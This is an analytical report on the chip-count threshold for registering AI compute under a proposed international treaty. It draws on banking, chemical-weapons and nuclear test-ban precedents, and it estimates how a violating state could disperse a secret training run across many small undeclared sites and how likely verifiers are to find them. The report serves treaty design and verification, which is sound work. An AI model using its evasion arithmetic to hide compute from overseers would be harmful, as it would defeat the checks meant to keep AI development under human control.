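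Since 1987, the Treasury has required banks to add related transactions together to prevent splitting. One large bank told GAO that it therefore collects details about the person making any transaction of $500 or more, in case several small ones add up to more than the official $10,000 threshold. Three other large banks read the same rules differently and collect these details only when a transaction exceeds $10,000.

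Exemptions haven't solved the problem of report volume. Banks may exempt some low-risk business customers, but representatives of large and regional banks said they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the report. Smaller banks found that many of their customers didn't qualify. Drafters of an exemption for university laboratories should first check that applying for it is less work than registering.

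### How much a higher threshold shortens the list

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. The 2023 equivalent was about $72,880, or about seven times as high, and GAO calculates that this threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. In the chemical register, a similar increase removes 7% of Schedule 3 plants from inspection, and a tenfold increase removes half of Schedule 2 plants.

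Negotiators therefore can't use a ratio from another field to predict how many owners a treaty would exempt from registration by raising the threshold from 16 chips to 100, because that depends on how many clusters of each size exist. They would learn more from a one-off survey of clusters before they fix the number than from any of these precedents.

Politicians have been slow to revise the cash threshold. A law that took effect in January 2021 required the Treasury to review it within a year, but by July 2024 the Treasury had still not reported. A bill from March 2025 would raise the amounts and adjust them for inflation every five years, according to congress.wiki. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he was considering higher thresholds that would also depend on how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules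 for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

A change in the same month went in the other direction, requiring certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026). There is some logic in treating these businesses differently, because in fiscal 2023 investigators opened nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, compared with less than 3% of those from banks. A treaty agency could likewise set different thresholds for different kinds of owner, provided it recorded which declarations its inspectors found useful. The Treasury still had no performance measure specific to cash reports after half a century.

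A bank regulator who raises a threshold from $10,000 to $72,880 restores the original rule, because prices have risen, but a chip threshold derived from a training cap needs no such correction. Sixteen H100-equivalents can do the same amount of computation in two years however cheap they become, and better algorithms make that computation more useful to a violator. As chips get cheaper, more owners will cross the threshold, but raising it to keep the register short would also weaken the limit. The Commerce Department's rule did not prohibit any training, so the department could plan to update its threshold as technology advanced, and it expected that this might hold down the number of companies affected.

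### Where chips differ from chemicals and cash

The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before it inspects a Schedule 2 chemical plant, which is too little time to dismantle a reactor and remove the traces. Two servers can be moved in a van, so a register of small clusters would go out of date faster than a register of factories. An inspector who found an empty room would learn little unless the owner had to report every move. The MIRI draft's rule on advance notice of transfers therefore makes sense, even though it is a burden for a laboratory that has a faulty chip.

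Verifying a chip register is easier because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, whereas thousands of plants make organic chemicals and anyone can obtain cash. If inspectors know how many chips the factories have produced, each registered cluster reduces the number they still have to find. An entry therefore helps even if no inspector ever visits the site, while a cash report contributes almost nothing unless someone reads it. This is a good reason to accept a longer list than the banking experience alone would justify, provided the production figures are reliable.

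Missing a case could also be more serious under a compute treaty. Financial investigators can overlook most money laundering and still run a useful system, because they are trying to reduce a common crime, whereas a compute treaty could fail if one developer trained one prohibited model. The OPCW's record on deadlines therefore looks alarming, though how alarming depends on which registrants are late. A forgotten cluster of 17 H100s would need nearly two years to reach the MIRI draft's training cap, so an agency could tolerate a fair number of late or careless laboratories with clusters that small, as long as nobody was coordinating them. An unregistered data centre with 10,000 chips would be much more dangerous, because it could reach the same cap in little more than a day.

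## How much undeclared compute could be spread below each threshold?

To perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year on undeclared compute, a state would need about 200 sites under a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, 32 under a threshold of 100, and four under a threshold of 1,000. Splitting accelerators among many sites, each below the threshold, is called dispersal. Undeclared compute means accelerators outside the register, whether their owner is lawfully below the threshold or hiding them in breach of the treaty.

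The MIRI draft already prohibits such a network because it counts chips that share a workload as one cluster. The prohibition only helps if someone finds the sites, so drafters need to know how many sites a violator would have to run and how likely verifiers are to notice them.

### The minimum number of sites

The number of sites follows from the same quantities that link a training cap to a chip count, plus one more:

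sites = target FLOP ÷ (threshold × speed per chip × utilisation × time × efficiency)

Efficiency is the fraction of the computation that remains useful when the sites are far apart. It is 1 if distance causes no loss and 0.5 if half the computation is wasted.

In 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP in a year, and 16 perform about 5 × 10²³. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in a year would therefore take about 200 sites of 16 chips each. The table gives the number of sites for other thresholds and for a smaller target, first with no efficiency loss and then with half the work lost. Counts are approximate, with any substantial fraction of a site rounded up.

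| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Sites for 10²⁵ FLOP | At half efficiency | Sites for 10²⁶ FLOP | At half efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 400 |
| 100 | 4 | 7 | 32 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Halving the efficiency of computing across sites doubles the number of sites needed when the work requires many of them, but makes no difference when one site is enough, because the work isn't split. The difficulty of working across sites therefore gives a treaty with a high threshold little protection.

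Nobody outside a few companies knows what the efficiency would be at this scale. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centres and assume that this makes the run cost 30% more, an efficiency of about 0.77. They think a cheating government could easily afford that. If that assumption holds here, the 200 sites become 260, which would hardly change a verifier's task.

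The total number of chips needed for a given amount of compute is the same at every threshold. With no efficiency loss, performing 10²⁶ FLOP in a year takes about 3,200 H100s, and 10²⁵ takes about 320. At 2025 prices, those chips would cost roughly $100 million and $10 million. A government could afford either, so the threshold matters mainly because it determines how many buildings, electricity contracts and technicians a violator needs.

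These targets are 10 and 100 times the MIRI draft's training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* used modelling to show that sites below the threshold could jointly exceed that cap. Both targets are still useful for comparing thresholds, because a run slightly over a cautious cap is probably less dangerous than one nearly as large as the world's largest.

The site counts also fall as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that would take 200 sites in the first year of a treaty would take 67 a year later and 22 the year after that. At the high end, the number would fall from 200 to four in a single year. Without an effective ban on AI research, any threshold would soon provide less protection than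 it did at first.

### The chance of discovery

Suppose each site has a 1% chance of being discovered in a year, independently of the others. The chance that verifiers discover at least one of *n* sites is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 87% for 200 sites, 27.5% for 32, 4% for four and 1% for a single site.

The higher chance of discovery is a strong argument for a low threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1,000 chips to 16 raises that chance from 4% to 87%, even if the verifiers have no better instruments or informants, because the violator has to take the same small risk 200 times.

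In this calculation, a violator doesn't lower the risk of detection by training more slowly. Spreading the run over two years halves the number of sites but doubles the time verifiers have to find each one, so 100 sites for two years carry the same 87% risk as 200 sites for one year. The slower run does cost less, because it needs half as many chips.

The 1% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If each site had a 0.1% chance of being discovered, verifiers would find at least one of the 200 sites only 18% of the time. Nobody has run such a search, so there is no data for estimating the true chance.

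MIRI is more confident of discovery because it expects a secret network for a frontier-scale model to need tens of thousands of sites. That figure is higher than 200 partly because it assumes a larger training run. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 1,000 sites under the original threshold. If the draft's memory limit multiplied that by five, as MIRI estimates, and half the work were lost, the run would need 10,000 sites. Even if each site had only a one in 5,000 chance of being discovered, verifiers would have about an 86% chance of discovering at least one.

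The timing of discovery also matters. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied provides information but not a warning. Halfway through a year-long run, the chance that verifiers have discovered at least one site is 63% if there are 200 sites and 15% if there are 32.

Whether 87%, or 63%, is good enough is a political question. Daley compares it to the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each government chose its number based on how much uncertainty it was willing to accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Negotiators on a compute treaty would similarly have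 to decide how large a secret run they must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability, before they could say which threshold is low enough.

### Why the sites would not be independent

One organisation would run all the sites in a dispersed network. It would probably buy the chips through the same channels, use the same cover story and send some of the same technicians from site to site. The sites would therefore be either all hard to find or all easy to find, depending on how good the organisation's security is.

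This makes discovery less likely than the simple calculation suggests, especially for the low threshold. Suppose the organisation is equally likely to be careful, with a 0.1% risk of discovery per site, or careless, with a 1.9% risk. The average risk is still 1%. But the chance that verifiers discover at least one of 200 sites drops from 87% to 58%, because a careful organisation usually escapes discovery and a careless one would have been caught with far fewer sites. For 32 sites the chance drops only from 27.5% to 24.5%, and for four it barely changes.

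Links between the sites also help verifiers. MIRI notes that inspecting one site might turn up evidence that leads to the rest of the network. A technician who has worked at 30 sites can report all of them. Managers and the researchers who use the results may know about the whole network without visiting a site. The risk that one of them talks does not depend much on the threshold, since even a project with four sites needs them.

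If discoveries are linked, a first discovery is less likely but would do more damage to the violator. That greater damage may matter more for a treaty that needs to stop the training run. Finding one of 200 unconnected sites would remove half a percent of the violator's computing power, while finding a technician shared by linked sites might end the project.

The calculation is also optimistic for verifiers because it assumes that finding any one site exposes the network. Each site would be lawful on its own, so inspectors would still have to connect it to the others, and MIRI accepts that a violator could make this difficult. If inspectors recognised only one in five of the sites they found as part of a network, the chance of exposure per site would be 0.2%, and the chance of exposing the 200-site network would fall to 33%.

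### Do middle thresholds serve verifiers worst?

Larger sites are easier to see, so the chance of finding a site can't be 1% at every size. At 1% per site, verifiers have an 87% chance of finding at least one of 200 small sites. To have the same chance with fewer, larger sites, they would need a 6% chance of finding each of 32 sites, a 40% chance for each of four, or an 87% chance for one.

Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what is visible from outside suggests that those figures would be hard to reach for sites of 100 or 1,000 chips, though perhaps not for a site of 10,000. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about detecting large sites. They estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a state that had the chips could probably hide a cluster of that size.

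A threshold in the middle might be the worst choice for verifiers. At a threshold of 16 chips, a violator needs many sites, and at 10,000, the largest undeclared sites are conspicuous. At 1,000, a few sites are enough and none is conspicuous.

The next table applies the idea to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 3,200 chips however the violator divides them among sites. It uses invented chances of discovery for each site and assumes that discoveries are independent. In the first case, staff and purchase records can still reveal small sites, while in the second, small sites are almost undetectable.

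| Sites and chips at each | Chance per site, first case | Chance of finding any | Chance per site, second case | Chance of finding any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 sites of 16 | 1% | 87% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 32 sites of 100 | 2% | 48% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 4 sites of 800 | 10% | 34% | 10% | 34% |
| 1 site of 3,200 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first case, verifiers do worst against the four medium-sized sites, as the argument predicts. But this result depends on the size of the sites, and the threshold limits only how large an unregistered site can be, so a violator can always use smaller ones. Under a threshold of 10,000 chips, a state could still keep its chips in groups of 800, and verifiers would have the same 34% chance as under a threshold of 1,000.

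A middle threshold is therefore no worse for detection than a high one, but it may not justify the extra registrations. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 1,000 would require perhaps 380 more owners to register and would not help verifiers detect this particular run. Detection starts to improve when the threshold falls below the cluster size that a violator would otherwise choose. In the first case, lowering it to 100 raises the chance of discovery to 48%, and lowering it to 16 raises it to 87%.

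In the second case, the 200 small sites are the hardest to find despite their number, so a violator would use them under any of the four thresholds, and the chance of detection would be 10% each time. The case for a threshold as low as 16 chips therefore depends on whether the chance of finding a site falls more slowly than its size. A 16-chip site is about a sixth of the size of a 100-chip site. The lower threshold helps verifiers if they are more than a sixth as likely to find the smaller site, but not if they are much less likely than that.

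Which thresholds count as "middle" also depends on the size of the secret run. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a year would take about 32,000 chips, or 32 sites of 1,000, so a threshold of 1,000 would be a substantial obstacle. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time would take only 320 chips, which a violator could spread across four sites even if the threshold were 100. A government that worries only about very large secret runs could reasonably accept a threshold that would be useless against small ones.

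The table also doesn't show whether finding a site would prove a violation. An undeclared site of 800 chips is a violation in itself under a threshold of 16 chips, but not under a threshold of 1,000. This favours the low threshold even if each site is equally likely to be found under both.

### The number of chips available to disperse

A state can't disperse chips it doesn't have. The amount of undeclared compute therefore has two limits, the number of chips the treaty's authorities have failed to account for and the number of sites the violator can run:

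usable chips = the smaller of (unaccounted chips) and (sites × threshold)

No one knows how many chips would escape the initial count. Koopmanschap and Barten infer from the gap between chips sold and chips with a known owner that on the order of a million are unaccounted for today, before any treaty has made owners declare them. MIRI guesses in *Preventing covert ASI development in countries within our agreement* (2025) that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would be unaccounted for once a treaty's verification is working. The next table uses both ends of that range and assumes, for illustration, that one violator has all the missing chips and can spread them across 50 secret sites without losing efficiency.

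| Threshold | Most chips 50 sites can hold | FLOP in a year with 500,000 unaccounted chips | FLOP in a year with 10,000 unaccounted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 800 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

With 500,000 missing chips, every increase in the threshold lets the violator use more undeclared compute. With 10,000, the violator runs out of chips between the second and third rows, so raising the threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 makes no difference. Good chip accounting can therefore partly substitute for a low threshold. If the authorities could reduce the number of missing chips below 800, all four thresholds would leave the same amount of undeclared compute.

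To rule out a hidden stock of 3,200 chips, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, a treaty would have to account for all but about one in 6,300 of the world's chips at the end of 2025. Barnett argues more generally that a treaty could account for a large share of all chips and still fail, because success depends on the absolute number left over. Plan A's target could leave about 17,000 chips missing in China, enough for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if one project controlled all of them. That project would need 17 sites under a threshold of 1,000 chips and more than 1,000 sites under a threshold of 16.

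Accounting for chips has a clear advantage over searching for buildings because it can work even when the chips are dispersed. A missing chip leaves a gap in the records whether it sits alone or beside 10,000 others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that chain-of-custody checks, which follow chips from one holder to the next, and whistleblower programmes could still work if a developer split its computing among small clusters, whereas searches for undeclared sites would become harder. Scher and Thiergart likewise recommend that verifiers track chips from the factory instead of relying on finding data centres.

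The number of missing chips should also shrink after the treaty begins if inspectors watch the factories, because chips eventually fail and a violator with no undeclared supply could not replace them. MIRI expects this to help but knows of no good estimate of how quickly chips wear out. The danger is greatest at the start, particularly if governments see the treaty coming. Barnett warns that they might stockpile chips before the restrictions take effect.

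A high threshold also adds to the stock, because it leaves more chips lawfully outside the register. If a tenth of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents not held by the seven largest owners are in clusters of up to 100, a quarter in clusters of up to 1,000 and half in clusters of up to 10,000, then thresholds at those sizes would leave roughly 450,000, 1.1 million and 2.2 million undeclared. Most of these chips would belong to honest owners in many countries, and no single state could use them all. But a government that decided to break the treaty could take control of the clusters on its own territory, and the authorities would have no list of them unless they also tracked individual chips.

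## Can a threshold be enforced below the size at which hidden clusters can be found?

A government can probably enforce a low threshold against most private owners on its own territory, because it can demand sales records, question staff and punish anyone who hides chips. Enforcing the same threshold against another government is much harder. Satellites can observe that government's territory without its consent, but open research suggests they can't reliably pick out a data centre smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Enforcing any lower threshold depends on documents and people willing to talk.

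### Cooling, power and size

Almost all the electricity that chips use ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building gives some idea of how much computing goes on inside. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of the smallest cluster that can be detected largely on how this equipment changes with the cluster's size.

A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. Its operator would normally use rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The facility needs only about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have cooling towers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have them, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building beside an array of cooling towers therefore stands out in a satellite image.

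Operators tend to cool clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents with air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also cool hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. About 3% of America's roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings, or nearly 180,000, have central chillers. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and ordinary packaged air-conditioning units can cool it. About 2.5 million American commercial buildings have such units.

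Smaller clusters are also harder to identify from their power use. A data centre draws a nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use less at night. A constant 10 megawatts is easy to see in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines look similar, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. At 1 megawatt, similar loads include those of large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and a load of 100 kilowatts does not stand out among those of millions of commercial customers.

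| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Usual cooling | What looks similar | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Heavy industry, much larger buildings | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Unclear |
| 100 | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning | Millions of ordinary buildings | Possibly quite difficult below this size |

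Power records are most useful when combined with images. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 megawatts day and night is worth inspecting. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might even visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre. But foreign verifiers can see power records only if the local utilities cooperate.

Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from one that hosts websites. Infrared images may show that a data centre is in use, because its temperature changes little during the day, but that would be true of both kinds. A satellite search therefore gives inspectors a list of buildings they must visit to find out what is inside.

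### The evidence for a floor of 10,000

The figure of 10,000 chips rests on only one test, of a classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025 to identify data centres from satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a small university cluster.

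Four misses are weak evidence, because a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results are compatible with a floor anywhere from about 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites the sample contained, which makes the perfect score above 10 megawatts hard to interpret.

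They also give no rate of false alarms. If a country had a million candidate buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 buildings. Recognising a data centre in an image is also easier than knowing which images to look at. Epoch AI, which searches for large data centres, warns that some are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It adds that many sites below 100 megawatts (ten times the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail) could together hold a significant amount of computing.

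Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number rests on a single open study. The study shows that a 10-megawatt facility can be detected, but not that smaller ones can't be, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public knows about. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the facility. Concealment raises the minimum size that can be detected, and they conclude that verifiers couldn't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

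Scher and colleagues put the detection limit at about the same size as Koopmanschap and Barten do, for somewhat different reasons. Scher and colleagues expect a site with more than 10,000 chips to have a large footprint, an electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect a small building with too much cooling for its size. Neither team reports a search of a real country, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

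The detection floor, measured in H100-equivalents, also rises as chips improve, because verifiers detect heat and power. Ten megawatts would run about 7,800 H100s in eight-chip servers, not counting cooling. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to about 14.3 kilowatts, so the same 10 megawatts would run B200s equivalent to nearly 13,000 H100s. Negotiators who want a threshold at the detection floor would do better to state it in megawatts, because they would have to keep recalculating a chip count.

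### The case for a threshold at the floor

If verifiers can't find unregistered clusters of a certain size, a duty to register them binds only owners who choose to comply. Koopmanschap and Barten make this point about control regimes in general, saying that a regime that can't find hidden facilities monitors only the computing power that owners choose to show. Under a threshold of 16 chips, inspectors would spend their time at a university that had declared its two H200 servers, while a secret government project would declare nothing.

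A low threshold could also increase mistrust. Scher and colleagues warn that the agreement might collapse if the United States and China suspected each other of secret development. With a low threshold, each would have reason to wonder about thousands of buildings in the other country that it could neither inspect nor rule out. A threshold of 10,000 chips would leave far fewer possible violations to worry about, and each government could check many of them from space.

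Supporters of this view have a precedent in the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Scher and colleagues themselves cite it as an example of a treaty that worked within the limits of verification.

### How the test ban left out underground tests

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to determine whether a complete test ban could be verified. They concluded that 160 to 170 land-based monitoring stations and ten ships, together with on-site inspections, could detect and identify explosions as small as 1 to 5 kilotons, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. American scientists soon found that the smallest explosion they could tell from an earthquake was about twice as large as the conference had estimated, and new studies suggested that a violator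 could disguise much larger explosions.

President Eisenhower proposed limiting the ban on underground nuclear tests to those "which can be monitored", and said research would allow the parties to extend it (Eisenhower, 1960, *The President's News Conference*). The American draft set the threshold at magnitude 4.75 on the Richter scale. The drafters chose seismic magnitude over explosive yield because the same bomb produces a weaker or stronger signal depending on the rock around it. They defined the threshold by what detectors measure, much as a compute treaty might use megawatts.

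The Soviet Union replied that both sides should also stop smaller underground tests for five years while they did the research. Eisenhower accepted the idea of a moratorium, provided the parties first signed the threshold treaty and agreed on the number of inspections. For a few months the two governments were close to a deal that combined a verified ban on tests above the threshold with an unverified promise not to test below it. Then, in May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the talks stalled.

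The Kennedy administration revived the threshold of 4.75 in 1961, but the two sides could not agree on inspections. The American draft called for 12 to 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, which would accept three. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which would have needed no inspections. Moscow rejected the offer and insisted on a complete ban, according to the Arms Control Association. By July 1963 Moscow had dropped that demand, and the negotiators set the complete ban aside and finished the limited treaty in ten days. It contained no special verification provisions, because each side could monitor the banned tests with its own instruments.

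### What the test ban implies for chips

The test ban shows that leaving out the hard cases can make a treaty possible. Years of argument over small underground explosions had blocked agreement on atmospheric tests, which everyone could detect. If negotiators on a compute treaty were similarly stuck over how many laboratories foreign inspectors may enter, a higher threshold might let them sign a treaty they otherwise never would.

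But the omission weakened the treaty. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judged that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, although it slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. The treaty was still worth having because moving tests underground kept most of the radioactive fallout out of the air. A compute treaty has no equivalent benefit, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if its developer trained it in a smaller building.

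Another problem with setting the threshold at the detection floor is that unregistered clusters could quickly exceed a low training cap. The owner of a lawful, unregistered cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP over a weekend, but would need more than three years to reach a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP. This threshold is therefore reasonable for a treaty with a high cap, but a treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would need some other way to discover what unregistered clusters are doing.

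Better detection does not necessarily lead negotiators to lower a threshold. By 1973, seismologists could reliably distinguish earthquakes from explosions of a few kilotons, according to a speech in the Congressional Record. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the superpowers negotiated the next year, still allowed underground tests of up to 150 kilotons. In a paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, American officials had predicted that research would reduce the size of the smallest identifiable explosion, but never to zero, and that accepting possible evasion below that size would be a "purely political decision".

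### The case for a threshold below the floor

The argument for a lower threshold is that inspectors have other ways to find chips besides looking at buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding existing chips that are hidden. They think only finding hidden chips becomes intractable as the threshold falls. If inspectors track new chips well, they need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the treaty begins, because no new chips can reach unmonitored sites afterwards.

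Below the floor, then, the main enforcement problem is the stock of chips sold before the treaty. Sales records cover much of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that data centres contain many other specialised components, so documents from the suppliers of those components could reveal a site whose chip purchases left no clear trail. It also suggests that inspectors check the design of data centres, as they do for nuclear facilities. This would help to rule out a hidden room for undeclared chips inside a declared building, which satellite images could not reveal.

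None of these methods depends on cooling towers, but most work less well on smaller clusters, because a small site has fewer staff who might talk and leaves fewer documents. Scher and colleagues rate how useful eleven methods would be for clusters of different sizes, both for a government searching its own territory and for other governments checking the result. The table gives their ratings for clusters of 16 H100-equivalents.

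| Method | Government searching at home | Other governments checking |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting | Very useful | Very useful |
| Monitoring the black market | Very useful | Very useful |
| Paying owners to hand over or store chips | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Sting operations | Very useful | Not useful |
| Supply-chain records | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Somewhat useful | Very useful |
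| Inspections | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Tracking through chip firmware | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Satellites and aircraft | Not useful | Not useful |
| Power monitoring | Not useful | Not useful |

These ratings are the drafters' judgements, and some look generous. Compulsory reporting can hardly be very useful to a foreign government that suspects the reporting government of lying. Inspectors also need a lead to know which of several million buildings to enter. Article V gives each state 120 days to find and declare every covered cluster, but the drafters' implementation plan allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, which shows how hard they expect the work to be. Two years is about as long as 16 H100s would need to reach the training cap, so the slower schedule is defensible,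 but the treaty text should then say two years. Otherwise, many states would be in breach on day 121 for missing a deadline that the drafters did not expect them to meet.

### Does detection have to be reliable?

Some supporters of the nuclear test ban thought critics were asking too much of verification. The US Defense Department wanted inspections of every unidentified seismic event above magnitude 5. An American official objected, in the *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny*, that deterrence does not require inspectors to cover every possible violation. He argued that a single secret test would not threaten anyone's security, and that a country that needed a series of tests would risk discovery each time.

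The argument applies to a secret training run only if the violator has to split the run among many sites. A low threshold would force such a split, so Keeny's reasoning favours one as long as the risk of detection at each small site is not close to zero.

Supporters of a low threshold argue that the owner of an unregistered cluster above it would have no innocent explanation, because failing to register is itself a violation. This is convincing for a cluster of 800 chips in a building that a ministry has never mentioned, but much less so for a biology department that has never heard of the treaty and has 18 H100-equivalents because it bought one B200 server. Chemical weapons inspectors' experience with late and faulty declarations suggests that innocent cases would be common.

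An undeclared cluster is good evidence of cheating only if it is well above the threshold. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would clearly breach a threshold of either 16 or 100. Lowering the threshold from 100 to 16 mostly adds violations that could easily be mistakes, although it also forces a careful violator to use smaller sites.

### Private owners and governments

Sales records can often show who bought a chip but, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, that may not lead directly to a facility.

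A government can usually enforce the threshold against a private owner if it knows who bought the chips, even if it doesn't know where they are. Suppose sales records show that a company bought 40 H100s and the register has no entry for it. Officials can ask the company where the chips are, search its premises and fine it if it lies. Its technicians can report it to the police, and the government can also offer to buy the chips or subsidise their storage. Some owners would still escape, particularly those who bought smuggled chips. But a cluster of 40 H100s would need almost ten months to reach MIRI's training cap, so finding most such clusters within a few months would still be useful. The objection that the rule binds only the honest is therefore too strong for private owners, because many people who would like to ignore a rule obey it when the seller has their name and address.

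A government that breaks the treaty, by contrast, runs the customs service, can order utilities to withhold data, and employs the police a whistleblower would have to turn to. Scher and colleagues accept that international oversight of a country's search for chips may not be enough if the country deliberately undermines the search.

Other governments would then have to rely on records kept outside that country. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. Those records help most with chips that crossed a border. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so China could compare American purchases with Taiwanese production records, if it trusted them. The United States would have a harder time with chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, because both the buyer and the seller are in China.

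Inspections on suspicion, which the draft calls challenge inspections, have a related weakness. Under Article III, they must be approved by consensus in an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. Read literally, that would let either country block an inspection of itself. Negotiators would have to rule out this veto in the detailed inspection rules, because a tip about a small site is no use unless inspectors can follow it up.

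A low threshold also gives rival governments little reassurance when verifiers find nothing. Suppose one government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is running a secret network of small sites. If verifiers had an 87% chance of exposing such a network within a year, a year without a discovery would lower that suspicion to about 3%. If they had only a 10% chance, it would fall to 18%. The threshold and the burden on honest laboratories would be the same in both cases. To raise the chance of detection from 10% to 87%, governments would need better chip records and better-protected informants, which a lower threshold would not provide.

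## Should there be one threshold or several, and how should it change?

Much of the burden of a low threshold comes from triggering registration, monitoring and relocation at the same chip count. A treaty could require only a short declaration from owners of small clusters and reserve inspections for larger ones. An undeclared cluster of 100 chips would still be illegal, but university machine rooms would not need cameras. Any fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve, so somebody also needs the power to change it.

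### Starting with the largest clusters

Scher and colleagues suggest in their notes on Article V that states could begin with the largest sites. In their example, states would have 10 days to declare and centralise every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another 30 days for those with more than 10,000. Smaller clusters would follow as intelligence services got better at finding them. Scher and colleagues warn that the delay might give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres.

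These deadlines are too generous for large sites. Under the drafters' assumptions, 10,000 H100s reach the training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days, so a site with that many chips could do that much training more than 30 times before day 40. An appendix to the draft has a faster schedule.

| Clusters above (H100-equivalents) | Under monitoring by | Time a cluster of this size needs to reach the cap |
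|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines roughly match the times in the last column, but only for the smallest clusters in each row. Inspectors might not reach a cluster of 900 chips until day 100, and by then it could have reached the cap seven times.

The schedule is safer than it looks, because owners would have to report all clusters of more than 16 chips to their own governments from the first day. Only locating and monitoring the clusters would happen in stages. Officials would also go straight to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips. Owners who wanted security or performance updates would have to accept software that tracks where their chips are.

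A treaty can therefore phase in inspections much more safely than declarations. If an owner has declared 60 chips with their serial numbers, an inspector who arrives 18 months later can still tell whether 20 are missing. A government that declares nothing gains little from a late inspection date, since inspectors don't know where its chips are.

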